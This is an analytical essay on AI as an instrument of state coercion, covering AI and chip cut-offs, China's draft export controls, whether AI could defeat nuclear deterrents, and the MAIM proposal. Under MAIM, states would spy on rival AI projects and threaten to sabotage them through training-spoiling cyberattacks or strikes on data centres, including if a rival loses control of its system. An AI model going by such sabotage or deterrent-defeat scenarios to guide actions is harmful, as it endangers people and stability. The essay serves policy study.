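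European officials protested but gave nothing up. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, but Reiners writes that France dropped its objections only after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU did not get its main request, guaranteed access to American chips and models. Washington can still cut Europe off, but there is no sign that it has used that power to extract any concessions.

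Europe was already searching for substitutes, and the shock strengthened that search. On 3 June the European Commission had proposed measures meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated that chips, cloud computing, AI and related software would need €422 billion of investment over a decade, but did not settle who would pay. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Researchers disagreed about whether Europe should build its own leading models or secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

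Chinese models that anyone can download are a quicker alternative. Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible because they perform about as well as American ones and cost much less to run. Europe will probably remain dependent on American AI for some years, but each cut-off gives it a stronger reason to pay for alternatives.

The longer American campaign to keep advanced chips from China is mostly not coercion either. It is closer to brute force, because it slows China down whether or not the Chinese government agrees to anything. Amodei supports it as a way to give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. He expects it to work for only a few years, because China is determined to make its own chips even if it can buy American ones.

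Fear of substitutes has already limited how hard the United States presses China. In 2025 it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips there, reasoning that tighter controls would hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Nuclear powers do not face this risk, because a country cannot escape a nuclear threat by switching suppliers.

The clearest concession came from the United Arab Emirates, whose leading AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment in 2024 so that it could work with American firms. G42 badly wanted American technology and could replace the Chinese equipment, so this is the kind of case in which withholding AI should work best. Even here, the United States was offering a reward as much as making a threat.

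### China's draft controls

China may soon have a similar instrument. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models that have certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, are above that size.

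The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. The revision, like the American order in June, came with no demand.

The draft could nevertheless increase China's leverage. It covers putting restricted models on computers abroad but leaves out access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer can use a model through an interface while the model stays on its developer's own computers. A government can order the developer to cut off that access, but it cannot take back a copy that a foreign company has already downloaded. If the rules make copies of the best Chinese models harder to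 obtain, Europeans will also have one less alternative to American AI. These effects are a forecast based on draft rules, and China has so far gained influence mainly by giving models away.

### Targets that have nuclear weapons

A country facing an AI-directed army could threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei considered this objection but was not sure the threat would work. He suggested that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

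*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between two degrees of military advantage, both conjectural. With what the paper calls subnuclear dominance, a state could subdue its opponents without touching their nuclear deterrents, for example by destroying their power grids and communications with a cyberweapon. With a strategic monopoly, it could also remove those deterrents and do as it liked. The paper mentions a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

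Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly very unlikely, because nuclear states would change their forces in response.

| How AI might defeat a deterrent | How its owner could respond, according to Fearon |
|---|---|
| Find submarines and mobile launchers | Add decoys, move them at random, or keep submarines in large lakes |
| Break into command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks and use random codes on paper |
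| Shoot down missiles | Use decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities |
| Brainwash or blackmail leaders and operators | No good answer, but such an ability would also threaten everything else |

His main point is that a disarming attack would be a single operation with thousands of uncertain steps, which nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Suppose that an attacker has to destroy 40 submarines, launchers and bombers, and has a 99 per cent chance with each. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 40 is:

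0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 per cent

The chance that something survived would be one in three, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Even if an AI system calculated better odds, its owner could not check them.

The attempts might not be independent, however. A cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop every weapon at once. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. His argument is weaker for a country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines. It also assumes that the defender has time to adapt. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. This is an example of the adaptation he describes, but it has taken many years, and AI might improve faster than navies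 can.

Amodei wrote that the attacks he described might not be feasible and that the deterrent might still work, but that the stakes were too high to rely on it. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure, though he doubts that anyone can know in advance which defences would work. He and Fearon disagree more about how much to prepare for a possibility that nobody can rule out than about the facts.

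A deterrent can also survive but fail to protect what is under attack. Amodei observed that a drone swarm might seem less severe than a nuclear attack but more severe than a conventional one, so the attacker might bet that the defender won't use nuclear weapons. Britain and Russia have already faced milder attacks, in which their land was invaded and they did not use nuclear weapons. AI-directed force could make such attacks more frequent and more successful.

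Fearon likens conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting risk. AI would make a state stronger in a conventional war but would not necessarily help it outbid a nuclear rival. The state might win a strip of borderland from a nuclear power, but if it demanded the capital, the other government would have every reason to accept great risk. Amodei also suggested that a country might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment for a nuclear response. That too is conjecture, and experiments on persuasion have so far found effects that mostly fade.

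Hiding bombs in foreign cities could be dangerous, even though it preserves deterrence. The bombs would be hard to guard and easy to misread as preparation for an attack. Fearon thinks a deliberate attempt to disarm a rival is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to try.

### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to intervene earlier, before anyone has AI that might defeat a deterrent. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Governments would spy on one another's AI projects. If one state seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, or to losing control of its own system, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and, if necessary, move on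 to physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try for a monopoly.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that the AI superpowers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. To keep this stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Data centres are large, fixed and vulnerable, but leading American and Chinese developers have not visibly slowed down for fear of sabotage, so the idea that the threat restrains anyone is still conjecture.

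Sabotage avoids some of the weaknesses of nuclear threats. It can be done in small steps, it need not kill anyone, and the damage to a data centre remains whether or not its owner gives in. A threat of sabotage is also easier to believe when the government making it thinks its survival is at risk.

Knowing when to act is much harder, because a data centre's uses look alike from outside. The threat would also be closer to compellence than deterrence, since it would have to stop something already under way. A government that halted its leading AI project would want assurance that its rivals had halted theirs.

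In another chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, Karl Mueller studies how a country could protect its AI projects from attack. According to the editors' summary, the country could make attacks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals reasons to leave it alone. Threats of retaliation are weak against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination because the victim may not know who was responsible. Secrecy makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, but it also hides the warning to stop, so engineers who blame a failed training run on faulty chips will simply start it again.

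The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, and think it particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. They also doubt that the winner of the race could dominate the losers completely. If it couldn't, bombing a data centre would be a very dangerous way to prevent a smaller harm. Mueller adds that what leaders believe matters as much as what is true, so a false report that a rival was close to success might be enough to start an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that carefully designed deterrence measures might be part of an alternative to racing.

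Nuclear history gives MAIM mixed support. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union threatened to do so in 1969, but neither attacked. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's enrichment plants, but unlike the United States and China, the most likely targets of MAIM, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Still, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in 2025 shows that a nuclear arsenal does not protect every valuable site, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. Limited sabotage of a nuclear power's AI project therefore seems possible, though nobody can be sure how much a nuclear power would tolerate.

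### How a narrow resource can block a broad one

A government can stop someone from using a broad resource against it by defeating the use that threatens it, or by removing something that all the uses require. It does not have to match everything the resource can do.

North Korea's warheads are an example of how nuclear weapons could prevent one use of an AI advantage, which is invasion. The country has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon argues that even a rival whose economy AI had made enormously richer could not safely invade it. But warheads would not help a state obtain AI that others refused to supply. If the United States and China both cut off a small nuclear state, it could hardly threaten to bomb them until they sold it some, because they would doubt the threat for the same reasons that states usually doubt nuclear demands.

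Rare-earth magnets, which go into cars, aircraft and missiles, show the effect of withholding something that many products need. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. China, which makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, was meanwhile restricting their export. In July the American government agreed to allow H20 sales again, and its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, connected this to an agreement on magnets. A product with a few industrial uses had helped to loosen a restriction on one of the world's broadest technologies. But the leverage from magnets, like that from AI, weakens as buyers find other suppliers, and finding those suppliers is one purpose of Pax Silica.

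Nuclear weapons do not have that weakness as a deterrent, because no commercial substitute can make a surviving warhead harmless. If AI-directed armies become as formidable as Amodei fears, weak states may want nuclear weapons more than they do now.

### A taboo on the worst uses

Amodei also proposed something closer to the nuclear taboo. He wants democracies to set firm limits on their own governments' use of AI, then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He would treat some cases of mass surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. He admitted that political support for international norms was weak.

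Such a taboo would make threats to send autonomous weapons across a border less believable, as the nuclear taboo does for nuclear threats. It would have little effect on cut-offs, which are not among the uses he listed.

A similar taboo on AI would be harder to establish than the nuclear taboo. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a security service can use AI to read messages in secret, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a person or a computer chose a drone's target. The nuclear taboo also formed after people had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and even then American leaders resisted it for years. Surveillance spreads gradually, without a single event that shocks the world.

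Amodei's exception for defense adds to the difficulty. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own people as entirely illegitimate, but thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves. The nuclear taboo allows a similar exception, since many people who condemn first use would accept retaliation. But it is usually clear who used a nuclear weapon first, whereas in a war between two armies of drones, each government could say that its own were defensive.
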